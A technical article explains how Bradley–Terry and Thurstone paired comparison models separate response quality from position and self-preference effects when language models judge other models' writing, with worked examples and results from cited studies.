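# Separating Source Bias from Position and Quality Effects in AI Judgments with Paired Comparison Models

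## Pairwise judging and the two basic models

Paired comparison measures attributes that have no natural unit. A judge looks at two items at a time and picks the one with more of the attribute, and a statistical model turns many such choices into a score for each item. Psychologists developed the method in the 1920s for attributes such as the excellence of handwriting, and food scientists later used it for taste tests. Developers of large language models now use it to evaluate their models' writing, often with another language model as the judge.

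A judge's choice between two texts depends on their quality, but it can also depend on which one the judge read first and who wrote them. An AI judge that seems to favor its own writing may therefore be choosing the better text or the one it read first. Paired comparison models help separate these effects because they express the tendency to choose one text over another as a sum, which can include separate terms for quality, order and authorship. Whether an analyst can estimate these terms separately depends on which comparisons they collected.

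### What a language-model judge does

The candidates are the systems being evaluated, and a response is one text that a candidate has written for one prompt. The judge is the language model or person that chooses between responses. In each comparison, the judge receives a prompt, two responses to it and instructions, and returns a verdict.

Instructions to the judge vary. In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) gave the judge two answers to the same question, told it that either might be wrong, and had it reply "1" or "2" for the answer in which it had more confidence. The judge prompt of Arena-Hard, a benchmark for chat models, is much longer. In the text that *EnGRICH* (2026) reprints, the judge first writes its own answer, then compares both responses with it and corrects their mistakes, and then weighs helpfulness, relevance, concision and, where needed, creativity. Writing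 its own answer first may bias the judge toward responses that resemble it. Arena-Hard verdicts are also graded, with options such as "significantly better". The two basic models need only a two-outcome verdict, although Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, describes extensions that allow for ties.

Language models are used as judges mainly because they are cheap. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) describes them as orders of magnitude cheaper than human annotators. Comparing answers is also easier than grading them. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, noted that tasters judge better with few samples in front of them at once, and something similar seems to hold for language models. Remeli and Hardt ranked candidates on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, with the small open model gpt-oss-20b as the judge. When the judge graded each answer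 separately as correct or incorrect, 38% of the pairs of candidates came out in the wrong order relative to their true accuracy, compared with 20% when it compared answers two at a time.

Leaderboards are the most visible use of pairwise judging. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a test of office work in which judges compare two submissions for the same task on analysis and on presentation. The evaluation firm converts the verdicts into Elo ratings, the scale used in chess. It draws the judge for each comparison from a panel of three models by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which it says reduces bias toward submissions from the same model or model family as the judge.

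Developers also use pairwise verdicts to train models. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026), a judge model compares every research idea in a group with every other, and each idea's share of wins becomes the reward for the model that proposed it. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) describes a more cautious scheme, in which the judge reads each pair in both orders and a response earns a reward only if it wins both times. Judge bias matters more in training than on a leaderboard, because the trained model is rewarded for imitating it. Developers also use pairwise verdicts to choose between variants of a model and to filter generated texts before anyone reads them.

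### Quality, position and source

Quality is what the evaluator wants to measure. The models below represent it as a quality score, and differences between scores predict judges' choices. The score has no meaning beyond predicting these choices, so if every judge in a study rewards long answers, length will count as quality unless the analyst brings in other evidence.

Position is where a response appears in the judge's prompt. It can change the verdict even though it has nothing to do with the response's merit. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), swapping the order of two summaries reversed between 24% and 53% of verdicts, depending on the judge.

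A source effect is a shift in the judge's choices that depends on who wrote a response, with quality and position held fixed. It includes self-preference, where the judge favors its own responses, and family preference, where it favors responses from models of its own family or developer. Remeli and Hardt, for instance, record whether each answer's author belongs to the judge's family and include a coefficient for it in their model. Both effects must work through the text itself, since an ordinary comparison doesn't identify the authors. The judge may recognize the style, or it may find the text familiar, meaning that it assigns the words a high probability. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) takes this second explanation from earlier work on self-preference.

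A label effect is different because the judge reads a statement about authorship, which may be false. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) labelled material "your own selection" or "another language model", both when the judge had selected it and when another model had. All ten judges gave higher scores under the first label, whatever the true origin. Without labels, self-preference largely disappeared once the researchers controlled for quality. An experimenter can attach any label to any text at random, but cannot assign true authorship this way because a text by a given model also reflects that model's quality. This makes self-preference and family preference much harder to measure than label effects.

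### Odds, log-odds and the logistic function

Suppose a judge prefers response A to response B in 75 of 100 comparisons, so the probability of choosing A is about 0.75. The odds of choosing A are this probability divided by the probability of choosing B, here 0.75/0.25 = 3. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, here about 1.10. A 50% chance has log-odds of 0, and a 25% chance has log-odds of about −1.10, so swapping the labels A and B changes only the sign of the log-odds.

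The logistic function leads back from log-odds to probability:

σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Thus σ(0) = 0.5 and σ(1.10) = 0.75. The function approaches 1, without reaching it, for large positive x and 0 for large negative x.

Log-odds are useful here because separate influences add up more sensibly on that scale than on the probability scale. Suppose a judge's log-odds shift by 0.5 toward whichever response comes first. If the two responses are equally good, the probability of choosing the first one rises from 50% to 62%. If the first response already had a 90% chance, the same shift raises it only to 94%, and from 99% it rises to 99.4%. The shift therefore changes the probability a lot for close pairs and very little for lopsided ones. This makes raw percentages, such as the share of verdicts that reverse when the order changes, hard to compare between studies, since one judge may reverse more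 often than another simply because its pairs were closer. It is better to define the position effect as a shift in the judge's log-odds toward the response shown first (negative if the judge favors the second), and to put source effects on the same scale.

### The Bradley–Terry model

The Bradley–Terry model gives each candidate i one quality score, θᵢ, and sets

P(i beats j) = σ(θᵢ − θⱼ)

The log-odds that i beats j are the difference between their scores. A difference of 1.10 means that i wins three times out of four.

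Ernst Zermelo devised the model at the end of the 1920s to rate the players in a chess tournament. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at it independently in 1952 through their work on taste tests, and Lester Ford did so again in 1957. They wrote it in terms of a positive "worth" πᵢ, with P(i beats j) = πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ), which is the same model with πᵢ = e^θᵢ. According to *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?*, Zermelo missed the usefulness of taking logarithms, while Bradley and Terry remarked that the logarithms of their estimates lie on a linear scale. The linear scale makes the model easy to extend, because terms for order or authorship can be added to the difference in scores.

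The model assumes that odds multiply along a chain. If A beats B with odds of 3 and B beats C with odds of 1.5, then A beats C with odds of 4.5. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, show that this property and a strength for each item are enough to derive the formula. The assumption fails if some candidates do especially well against particular rivals, or if a judge switches criteria from pair to pair.

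Statisticians will recognize a logistic regression. Each comparison is one row of data and each candidate is one column. The row holds 1 for one member of the pair, −1 for the other and 0 for everyone else, and the outcome is 1 if the first member won:

| Comparison | Column A | Column B | Column C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| B against C | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| A against C | 1 | 0 | −1 |

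Regressing the outcomes on these columns without an intercept gives the scores as coefficients, and any standard statistical package can do this. If the analyst always codes the response shown first as 1, an intercept would measure any advantage of being shown first.

Every row of the table adds up to zero, so raising all three scores by 10 changes neither the differences between them nor the predicted probabilities. The differences are therefore identified, meaning that unlimited data would determine them, but the overall level of the scores is not. The analyst has to fix that level by convention, either by making the scores add up to zero or by setting one candidate's score to a chosen value. Artificial Analysis does the latter on its office-work scale, where it gives one setting of GPT-5.5 a rating of 1000.

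Paired comparisons do not show how good or well liked the items are in absolute terms, and this limits what a high score means. Cattelan (2012) points out in *Models for Paired Comparison Data* that two people can express identical preferences even if one likes all the items and the other dislikes them all. A high score means that a candidate beats its rivals, which may be poor.

### Why the comparisons must connect

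The data identify score differences only between candidates linked by comparisons, either directly or through other candidates. If the candidates fall into two groups with no comparisons between them, an analyst could add 10 to every score in one group without changing the fit. Two leaderboards with no candidate in common form such groups.

The model can compare two candidates that were never paired, as long as they are linked through other candidates. Bradley discusses a taste test with 372 comparisons among four variants of a product, in which the third and fourth variants were never compared with each other. Both had been compared with the first and second, so the model could still place them on one scale. Their fitted worths were 0.229 and 0.143, which gives the third variant a 62% chance of beating the fourth. Filling such gaps is the model's main practical advantage over simple win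 rates, which depend on which opponents a candidate was paired with. But it relies entirely on the assumption that odds multiply across pairs, which direct comparisons of the third and fourth variants would have tested.

Finite estimates require more than a connected graph. Hunter restates a condition due to Ford that, for every division of the candidates into two groups, some member of each group must have beaten some member of the other. If a new model wins all of its 200 comparisons, the fit keeps improving as the model's score rises, so the best estimate of that score is infinite. The same problem occurs if the recent models in a study win every comparison with older ones, even if no single model is undefeated. It is likely when evaluators compare the newest systems with much weaker ones. Cattelan lists two remedies that give finite estimates, a penalty on extreme scores and a correction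 that reduces the bias of the estimates.

### Fitting three candidates

Suppose a judge has compared each pair of three candidates 40 times, with no position or source effects. The counts in this table are invented, and the last column shows the result of the fit.

| Pair | Wins | Observed share | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 30–10 | 0.750 | 0.763 |
| B against C | 24–16 | 0.600 | 0.613 |
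| A against C | 34–6 | 0.850 | 0.837 |

The usual method is maximum likelihood, which picks the scores that make the observed verdicts as probable as possible. If wᵢⱼ is the number of times i beat j, and the verdicts are independent of one another, the logarithm of that probability is the sum, over all ordered pairs, of

wᵢⱼ · log σ(θᵢ − θⱼ)

With equal scores for all three candidates the sum is 120 × log 0.5 = −83.2. The best scores raise it to −66.4.

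One can find these worths by hand with a classical procedure that Hunter describes and that goes back to Zermelo. It starts with arbitrary worths, such as one third each. Each round replaces every candidate's worth with its total number of wins divided by the sum, over its opponents, of nᵢⱼ/(πᵢ + πⱼ), where nᵢⱼ is the number of comparisons between the two, and then rescales the worths to add up to 1. A has 64 wins, B has 34 and C has 22. Their worths are 0.533, 0.283 and 0.183 after one round, 0.600, 0.248 and 0.153 after two, and eventually settle at 0.664, 0.206 and 0.130. Under Ford's condition, the procedure reaches the unique maximum wherever it starts.

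Taking logarithms and setting C to zero gives scores of 1.63 for A and 0.46 for B. The observed odds did not quite multiply as the model requires, since 3 × 1.5 is 4.5 but A beat C with odds of 5.7. The fitted odds for A over C are 5.1, and the odds for the other two pairs are adjusted slightly to match.

At the maximum of the likelihood, each candidate's expected number of wins equals its actual number. For A this is 40 × 0.763 + 40 × 0.837 = 64. The scores therefore depend only on the win totals and the schedule of comparisons. Who beat whom affects only how well the model fits.

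The uncertainty in these estimates is easy to overlook in a ranking. The gap between A and B is 1.17, with a standard error of 0.31, and the gap between B and C is 0.46, with a standard error of 0.28. Forty comparisons per pair are enough to put A first but not to settle the order of B and C. These figures assume that the 120 verdicts are independent, which is doubtful when one judge reads many responses to the same prompts.

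Some judges report a probability instead of a verdict. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, describe a "soft" version of the model that uses this probability in place of the 0 or 1 in the likelihood. If the reported probabilities agree with the model, both versions produce the same ranking. In practice the probabilities often do not agree with the model, and the 0-or-1 version sometimes does better.

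### Thurstone's model

The Bradley–Terry formula does not explain why a judge would contradict itself. The psychologist Louis Thurstone had started from such contradictions in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). He observed that people comparing the same two specimens on different occasions give different answers, and concluded that the impression a specimen makes varies.

In Thurstone's model, each item i has a scale value Sᵢ. Each time a judge looks at the item, the judge forms an impression drawn from a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean Sᵢ and a standard deviation that Thurstone called the discriminal dispersion. When comparing items i and j, the judge picks the one with the larger impression. The difference, i's impression minus j's, is also normally distributed. Its mean is Sᵢ − Sⱼ, and its variance is the sum of the two impressions' variances minus twice their covariance.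 The probability that i wins is the probability that this difference is positive.

In this general form the model has too many unknowns for a small study. By Thurstone's count, n items bring 2n − 1 unknowns even with a single correlation for all pairs, and a complete set of comparisons yields n(n − 1)/2 observed proportions. Four items give six proportions for seven unknowns, so a study needs at least five items, which give ten proportions for nine unknowns. This is an early identification argument, and the same kind of counting applies whenever one adds a term for position or source.

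Thurstone therefore set out five cases of increasing simplicity. Case V, the simplest, assumes that all items have the same dispersion and that impressions are uncorrelated. With the dispersion as the unit of measurement, the standard deviation of the difference is √2, and

P(i beats j) = Φ((Sᵢ − Sⱼ)/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. A regression that uses Φ in place of the logistic function is a probit model, so Case V is to probit regression what Bradley–Terry is to logistic regression. If i wins 75% of the time, the corresponding point on the bell curve is 0.674, and the items lie 1.414 × 0.674 = 0.95 dispersions apart.

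Thurstone warned against assuming equal dispersions without an experimental test, and *Equally Often Noticed Differences* gives an example of the error that can result. Suppose item B lies above A by one of A's dispersions, C lies above B by one of B's dispersions, and the dispersion grows by half at each step. The gap from B to C is then one and a half times the gap from A to B, yet B beats A in 71% of comparisons and C beats B in 71%. Case V would therefore give equal estimates for the two gaps. A language model that sometimes writes excellent responses and sometimes broken ones resembles the more dispersed item, so Case V may be inadequate for comparing it with a steadier model.

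The assumption of zero correlation raises similar doubts. Thurstone noted that a judge's generous mood raises the impressions of both specimens, while contrast between the specimens pushes the impressions apart. Later Thurstonian models estimate such correlations.

### How much the choice of curve matters

Hamilton and colleagues explain that Thurstone's account also leads to the Bradley–Terry model if the impressions follow a Gumbel distribution instead of a normal one. Roughly speaking, the curve is normal if a judge's impression of a text is the average of many small stimuli, and logistic if it is the strongest of them. Nobody can observe which of these happens in a person, let alone in a language model, so the choice between the curves has to rest on fit and convenience.

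A logistic coefficient is about 1.7 times the corresponding probit coefficient, so comparing the shapes of the two models requires a common scale. After rescaling, the models give the following probabilities.

| Difference in log-odds | Logistic curve | Normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.722 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.880 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.961 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.991 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.998 |

The two curves stay within a percentage point of each other for differences up to about 3. For the three invented candidates, Case V gives fitted probabilities of 0.761, 0.612 and 0.840, against 0.763, 0.613 and 0.837 from Bradley–Terry. 120 verdicts are far too few to tell the two models apart. Bradley also reports that they give very similar results in applications, including a comparison of carbon papers for typewriters.

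The two curves differ in the tails. At a gap of 5, the weaker candidate wins about 7 times in 1,000 under the logistic curve and fewer than 2 times under the normal one. This matters when an analyst predicts a lopsided pair from a chain of closer ones. If A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, Bradley–Terry predicts that A beats C 98.8% of the time and Case V predicts 99.5%, which is 12 upsets in 1,000 compared with 5. It also matters when a strong candidate loses a comparison by accident, for example because the software misread a verdict. Case V assigns such an upset a much lower probability, so a single one pulls the scores closer together than it would under Bradley–Terry.

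Close pairs provide most of the information for estimating a shift from order or authorship, and for these pairs the choice of curve has little effect beyond the change of scale. Bradley–Terry is therefore preferable for its convenience. Its coefficients translate directly into odds and, as Bradley noted, it has more extensions. Thurstone's model is better when correlated impressions are the main subject of the study.

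### Judge sensitivity

So far one judge has made all the choices. When several judges compare the same candidates, some respond more sharply than others to the same difference in quality. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, add one number per judge to the model:

P(judge k prefers i to j) = σ(γₖ(θᵢ − θⱼ))

The multiplier γₖ is judge k's sensitivity, the slope that relates a difference in quality to the judge's log-odds. For a quality difference of 1, a judge with a sensitivity of 2 picks the better candidate 88% of the time, compared with 73% for a sensitivity of 1, 62% for 0.5, and 50% for 0. In Thurstone's terms, a sensitive judge's impressions vary little from one occasion to the next. Qian and colleagues use the same model but divide the quality difference by a judge-specific constant instead of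 multiplying it, and they compare this constant to the temperature setting that makes a language model's output more or less random.

With a single judge, sensitivity can't be separated from the scores, because doubling all the scores and halving the sensitivity leaves every probability unchanged. With two or more judges and candidates of unequal quality, the ratios between sensitivities are identified, and Xu and colleagues fix the overall scale by requiring the logarithms of the sensitivities to sum to zero. They also caution that a high sensitivity means close agreement with the ranking the judges jointly imply, which is not the same as being right. If most of the panel shares a bias, the judge that shares it most consistently may look the most sensitive.

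In simulations by Xu and colleagues, the model that treated all judges as equally sensitive produced 95% confidence intervals that missed the true scores too often. More data made this worse because the intervals shrank around estimates that stayed biased. Sensitivity also determines how large a source effect is in units of quality. A shift of 0.5 in log-odds equals half a unit of quality for a judge with a sensitivity of 1, but a full unit for a judge with a sensitivity of 0.5.

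An unreliable judge can also be described by how often it reverses the proper verdict, rather than by a slope. Artificial Analysis fits its office-work ratings with Crowd-BT, a model from crowdsourcing research that gives each annotator a fixed probability of such a reversal. An annotator who reverses 10% of verdicts does so however large the gap in quality, whereas under a slope errors disappear as the gap grows. Xu and colleagues argue that the slope suits language models better, because these models rarely behave like careless or hostile workers and differ mainly in how well they distinguish small differences in quality.

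Neither version covers every disagreement between judges. In an example from Bradley and Terry's original 1952 paper, two tasters compared roast pork from hogs on three diets, five times for each pair of diets. The three diets won 1, 7 and 7 comparisons with the first taster, and 7, 5 and 3 with the second. The pooled totals of 8, 12 and 10 give no sign that the diets differ (a chi-square of about 1.1 on two degrees of freedom). The test for disagreement between the tasters gives about 8.5, also on two degrees of freedom. Chance would produce a value that large roughly once in seventy trials, although this is only an approximation with fifteen comparisons per taster. The first taster ranked diet 1 last and the second ranked it first. A difference in sensitivity can't account for this, because a positive slope changes the size of the gaps between items but not their order. Accounting for it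 requires a term for one judge's liking for one particular item, and a language model's preference for its own responses is a term of that form.

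## Estimating the effect of presentation order

Presentation order is easier to study than authorship because the evaluator chooses it. The evaluator can show the judge the same two responses in both orders, so any change in the verdict comes from the order or from chance. In the 1970s, statisticians added an order term to the Bradley–Terry model to account for order effects in taste tests and home advantage in sport, and the same term works for language-model judges.

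### From a multiplier to a constant

In 1977 Roger Davidson and Robert Beaver proposed multiplying the worth of whichever item comes first by a constant. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, give the formula. With c for the constant, and with i shown first, it is

P(i beats j) = cπᵢ / (cπᵢ + πⱼ)

If c is above 1 the judge favors the first item, and if c is below 1 the second. The odds that i wins are c times πᵢ/πⱼ. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum. With β = log c, the log-odds that i beats j are

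θᵢ − θⱼ + β if i comes first

θᵢ − θⱼ − β if j comes first

The constant β measures the position effect on the same scale as the quality scores. If c is 2, for example, β is 0.69 and the first of two equally good responses wins two times in three.

β is the intercept in the regression described in the previous section. *Tractable Ridge Regression for Paired Comparisons* (2024) describes this as the typical way to model order, and the software package documented in *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025) offers it as an option. Maximum likelihood imposes the same conditions as in the basic model and also requires the expected number of wins for the first slot to equal the actual number.

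### One pair in both orders

Suppose a judge picks response A over response B in 90% of comparisons when A comes first and in 40% when A comes second. The log-odds for A are 2.20 and −0.41. Half their sum, 0.90, is the difference in quality, and half the gap between them, 1.30, is the position effect. Without the position effect, A would win 71% of the time.

It helps to look at the verdicts in pairs, one from each order. If the two verdicts are independent, there are four possible results.

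| Verdicts in the two orders | Probability |
|---|---|
| A both times | 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 |
| B both times | 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 |
| First response both times | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 |
| Second response both times | 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 |

In the top two rows, the judge makes the same choice in both orders, and A wins six times as often as B. The quality difference is half the natural logarithm of 6, or 0.90. In the bottom two rows, the judge changes its choice when the order is swapped, and it picks the first slot 13.5 times as often as the second. The position effect is half the natural logarithm of 13.5, or 1.30.

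The ratio in the bottom two rows equals e^(2β) whatever the difference in quality. An analyst can therefore pool reversals from pairs with small and large quality differences and estimate β without estimating quality. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this method, called conditional logistic regression, to measure the position effects of 18 judges. Its calibration data contained 4,201 sets of repeated comparisons of the same two responses. Only 2,635 carried information about position, because in the others the judge chose the same response every time.

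### When the data identify the order effect

If the comparisons connect all the candidates, showing pairs in both orders is sufficient to identify the order effect, but it is not necessary. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact condition. With N candidates, the model estimates N − 1 differences in quality and one order effect. Its regression table has one column for each candidate and one for order. The data identify all N quantities exactly when this table has rank N, meaning that N of its columns are linearly independent.

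The condition fails when a change in the quality scores can cancel out a change in the order effect. Suppose an evaluator compares two new models with two older ones and always shows the new model first. Adding 0.5 to the scores of both new models and subtracting 0.5 from β leaves every predicted probability unchanged. Collecting more data with this design therefore can't determine whether the new models are better or the judge favors the first slot.

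Cai and colleagues also state the condition in terms of loops. A loop starts at any candidate and follows comparisons from one candidate to the next until it returns to the start. Each step counts +1 if it goes from the response shown first to the response shown second, and −1 if it goes the other way. If the comparisons connect all the candidates, the order effect is identified exactly when some loop has a nonzero total. In the example with new and old models, every loop adds up to zero. The simplest loop with a nonzero total is a pair shown in both orders, since the step from A to B and the step back each count +1.

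Under this condition, β may still be identifiable in a study that never swaps a pair. Suppose the evaluator always shows A before B, B before C, and A before C. The loop from A to B to C and back to A adds up to 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, which meets the condition. But the estimate then depends entirely on the assumption that odds multiply along a chain. In the invented example from the previous section, A beat C with odds of 5.7, while the other two pairs implied 4.5. If those 120 comparisons had all been in alphabetical order, the model with an order term would fit them perfectly, with a β of −0.23, but a judge that switched criteria between pairs could have produced the same mismatch. The estimate would also be imprecise, with a standard error of about 0.66, compared with about 0.21 if the evaluator had shown each pair 20 times in each order. Evaluators should therefore swap pairs even where the loop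 condition doesn't require it.

Cai and colleagues' model gives each judge its own quality scores, so the condition applies to each judge separately. If the judges' scores share a common structure, data from the other judges can help estimate the scores of a judge with few comparisons, so that judge needs less data of its own.

Even when β is identified, its estimate can be infinite. This happens when a judge picks the first response every time, just as an undefeated candidate has an infinite estimated score. Butler and Whelan describe a procedure that finds such cases before fitting by tracing which candidates have beaten which others, and in which position. Liu and colleagues instead add a small penalty, the Jeffreys correction, which keeps the estimate finite.

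Cai and colleagues tested the effect of showing most comparisons in only one order. They collected more than 410,000 judgments from 21 language models on three benchmarks, with every comparison shown in both orders. They then kept only the five judges most sensitive to order and discarded 95% of the swapped copies. A fit that ignored both order and judge identity became much worse at predicting human votes, while the fits with order terms remained stable. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the order term, because the weaker fit also left out differences between judges.

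### Judges differ in size and direction

With several judges, each needs its own constant. Combining this with the judge sensitivities γₖ from the previous section, the log-odds that judge k picks response i, shown first, over response j are

γₖ(θᵢ − θⱼ) + βₖ

A single β for all judges would be misleading because some judges favor the first response and others favor the second. By Liu and colleagues' estimates, GLM-4.5-Air would pick the first of two equally good responses 97% of the time, DeepSeek's chat model 47%, and Llama-4-Scout 14%. The average over such judges could be close to zero even if most of them strongly favor one position. Cai and colleagues also found effects of both signs among their 21 judges, and they derive tests of whether a judge has any order effect and whether two judges have the same one.

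The effect may also vary from pair to pair for the same judge. The most flexible model in Butler and Whelan treats a team at home and that team away as two separate competitors. In judging, each candidate would get one score for the first slot and another for the second. This doubles the number of scores, so it is only practical with a lot of data for each candidate.

An option with fewer parameters is to let the order effect depend on strength. Glickman (2025), in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, proposes a model for chess in which order can matter more between strong players, and applies it to US Chess Open games between 2006 and 2019. A simple version for judges would replace β with β + δ(θᵢ + θⱼ)/2, where δ measures how much the position effect grows with the average quality of the pair. However, *Tied Pools and Drawn Games* (2025) finds Glickman's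 plotted data unconvincing and leaves order out, partly because chess organizers usually balance who moves first. Chess is also a poor guide to language models because a response cannot exploit its position in the prompt the way a strong player exploits the first move.

A single constant per judge seems to summarize the position effect adequately even if the true effect varies. Cai and colleagues simulated four judges whose position effects varied from pair to pair, with a standard deviation of up to 1 in log-odds, and fitted one constant to each judge. The typical error in a judge's average position effect rose from 0.04 to 0.11. Assuming no position effect gave an error of 0.68. An analyst who suspects that a judge's position effect depends on quality can add the δ term and check whether it improves predictions for new comparisons.

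### Reversals in more than half of pairs

Evaluators often report how often verdicts reverse when they swap the order of the responses. A high rate might mean a strong position effect or a judge that answers almost at random. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) points out that random answering alone can raise the reversal rate only up to a limit.

Suppose the judge picks one of the two responses with the same probability p in both comparisons, independently and regardless of order. It reverses itself if it picks different responses in the two comparisons, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). This probability is at most one half, reached when p is one half, so its average over pairs with different values of p is also at most one half. A true reversal rate above 50% therefore means that the judge's choices depend on the order.

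Awuni and colleagues had judges from four open-weight model families compare responses to 194 prompts in both orders, which gave 4,656 pairs of verdicts. The verdicts reversed in 55.4% of pairs overall, with rates of 78.8% for Gemma, 53.4% for Yi, 47.3% for Llama and 42.1% for Qwen. Gemma's rate is far higher than independent noise could produce. Yi's is less conclusive because, with 1,164 pairs per judge, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points if all pairs are independent, and probably larger because six pairs share each prompt.

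A reversal rate below 50% doesn't rule out a position effect. Under the order model, a judge with a β of 1 reverses 61% of verdicts when the responses are equally good but only 13% when their quality differs by 3 in log-odds. Nearly all of the 24% to 53% range from the summary-judging study is therefore compatible with either explanation. The direction of the reversals is more informative than their number. If order has no effect, a judge should choose the response shown first in both orders as often as it chooses the one shown second in both orders. In the example with A and B, these outcomes had probabilities of 0.54 and 0.04, an imbalance that would reveal a position effect at any overall rate of reversal.

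### Ties, real and artificial

Many judges are also allowed to declare a tie. The simplest treatment is to count a tie as half a win for each side. Butler and Whelan note that this violates the model's assumption of two possible outcomes but can work well if the aim is only to estimate strengths.

Davidson had proposed a proper model for ties in 1970. Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019), in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*, set out its properties. The three outcomes have probabilities proportional to these quantities:

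| Outcome | Proportional to |
|---|---|
| i wins | πᵢ |
| j wins | πⱼ |
| Tie | ν√(πᵢπⱼ) |

The parameter ν measures how readily the judge declares ties. Two equally good responses tie with probability ν/(2 + ν), which is 20% if ν is 0.5. If one response has nine times the worth of the other, the tie rate falls to 13%. When there is no tie, the odds between i and j are the same as in the Bradley–Terry model. If every candidate is compared with every other equally often, the model ranks them in the same order as a league table that gives two points for a win and one for a tie.

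*Tractable Ridge Regression for Paired Comparisons* instead models ties with a threshold. The judge perceives a difference between the responses, as in Thurstone's account, and declares a tie if that perceived difference falls within a band around zero.

An order effect changes where ties occur. If the judge favors the first slot, a tie is most likely when the second response is better by just enough to offset that advantage, so ties are not evidence of equal quality. In the data from Cai and colleagues, tie rates ranged from 0.2% to 24.7% depending on the judge and the benchmark, so ν should also differ between judges. They excluded another judge that declared a tie in more than half of its comparisons on every benchmark. They then dropped the remaining ties, but reached the same broad conclusions when they counted them as half wins instead.

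Evaluators also often create artificial ties by recording a tie when a judge picks A in one order and B in the other. This protects against a judge that always picks the same slot, but it discards which slot the judge favored. As the four-way table showed, the information about β comes from these reversed pairs. After the conversion, a judge that always picks the first response looks the same as one that always picks the second, and both look like a judge that finds all responses equally good.

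The conversion also distorts the estimate of quality. In the example with A and B, A would win 71% of comparisons without the position effect, but 58% of pairs reverse. Counting the reversed pairs as half wins gives A 65%, and dropping them gives A 86%. Dropping them squares the true odds, because a response must then win in both orders to count.

Awuni and colleagues found that judges gave responses from their own model family 6.7 percentage points of extra support when reversed pairs counted as ties, and 21.1 points when the analysis used only consistent pairs. They caution that selecting consistent pairs changes the mix of judges and comparisons, and they do not treat 21.1 as a corrected estimate. Even with an unchanged mix, requiring the same response to win in both orders would have raised the figure.

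### Why averaging over orders flattens quality

The most common remedy for position effects is swap-and-average, in which the evaluator shows the judge each pair in both orders and averages the two verdicts. This removes the bias toward one position, but Liu and colleagues show that it also makes the judge look less responsive to quality than it is.

Let x be the quality advantage of one response over the other. The judge picks it with probability σ(γx + β) when it comes first and σ(γx − β) when it comes second. The average is

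m(x) = ½ [σ(γx + β) + σ(γx − β)]

When the responses are equally good, x is 0 and the two terms in the brackets add up to 1, so m(0) is one half and no lean remains.

Sensitivity depends on how fast m rises as x moves away from 0. The slope of the logistic function is σ(1 − σ), so at x = 0 both terms rise at the rate γσ(β)(1 − σ(β)), and so does their average. Dividing by m(1 − m), which is ¼ at x = 0, converts this rate to log-odds and gives 4γσ(β)(1 − σ(β)).

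Now let D be the probability that the judge picks the first of two equally good responses, minus the probability that it picks the second. This is 2σ(β) − 1, which equals tanh(β/2). Substituting σ(β) = (1 + D)/2 gives a slope of

γ(1 − D²)

The judge's true sensitivity is γ, but averaging reduces the measured sensitivity to γ(1 − D²). The loss grows from small to severe as the position effect gets stronger.

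| β | First of two equal responses chosen | D | Remaining sensitivity, 1 − D² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.24 | 94% |
| 1 | 73% | 0.46 | 79% |
| 2 | 88% | 0.76 | 42% |
| 3 | 95% | 0.91 | 18% |

This happens because the logistic curve is nearly flat at its ends. A strong lean toward one position pushes the probabilities for the two orders there, one near 1 and the other near 0, so a difference in quality hardly changes them or their average. Collecting more verdicts doesn't fix this.

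Averaging the log-odds would avoid the problem. Cai and colleagues note that β then cancels exactly, leaving the quality difference, as it did for A and B. A single verdict has no log-odds to average, so the analyst has to fit a model with an order term. If a judge reports probabilities, the analyst could average the log-odds directly, but Qian and colleagues, who proposed the "soft" model in the previous section, average the probabilities instead.

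The factor 1 − D² is accurate only when the candidates are nearly equal in quality, because the flattening weakens as the quality gap grows. In the example with A and B, the averaged share of 65% corresponds to log-odds of 0.62, which is 69% of the true 0.90, while the formula gives 67%. Cai and colleagues prove that this unevenness prevents any set of Bradley–Terry scores from exactly reproducing the averaged probabilities whenever three candidates have all met one another, apart from rare coincidences in the scores. The error is minor when position effects are small.

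The flattening matters little to an evaluator who has one judge and only wants a ranking, because under this model averaging never changes which of two responses the judge prefers. *Tied Pools and Drawn Games* is also right that balancing cancels the imbalance in chess, where the order effect is small. The flattening does matter when an evaluator compares judges by their sensitivity, gives more weight to sensitive judges, or reports win probabilities. Averaging also shrinks self-preference by about the same factor as quality effects, because both stay with the response when the order changes. If Gemma's reversal rate of 78.8% came from position alone, its averaged verdicts would retain about 42% of their sensitivity near equal quality. If the responses also differed in quality, it would take a stronger position effect to produce the same reversal rate, and the retained sensitivity would be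 lower.

Presentation order has to be balanced within each pair. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 1 and a β of 1, and the better response comes first in 40% of comparisons. Liu and colleagues calculate that a model without a position term would estimate the sensitivity at 0.53, compared with the 0.79 that the formula gives for balanced orders. This can happen even when both slots are used equally often overall.

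### How much position matters in real verdicts

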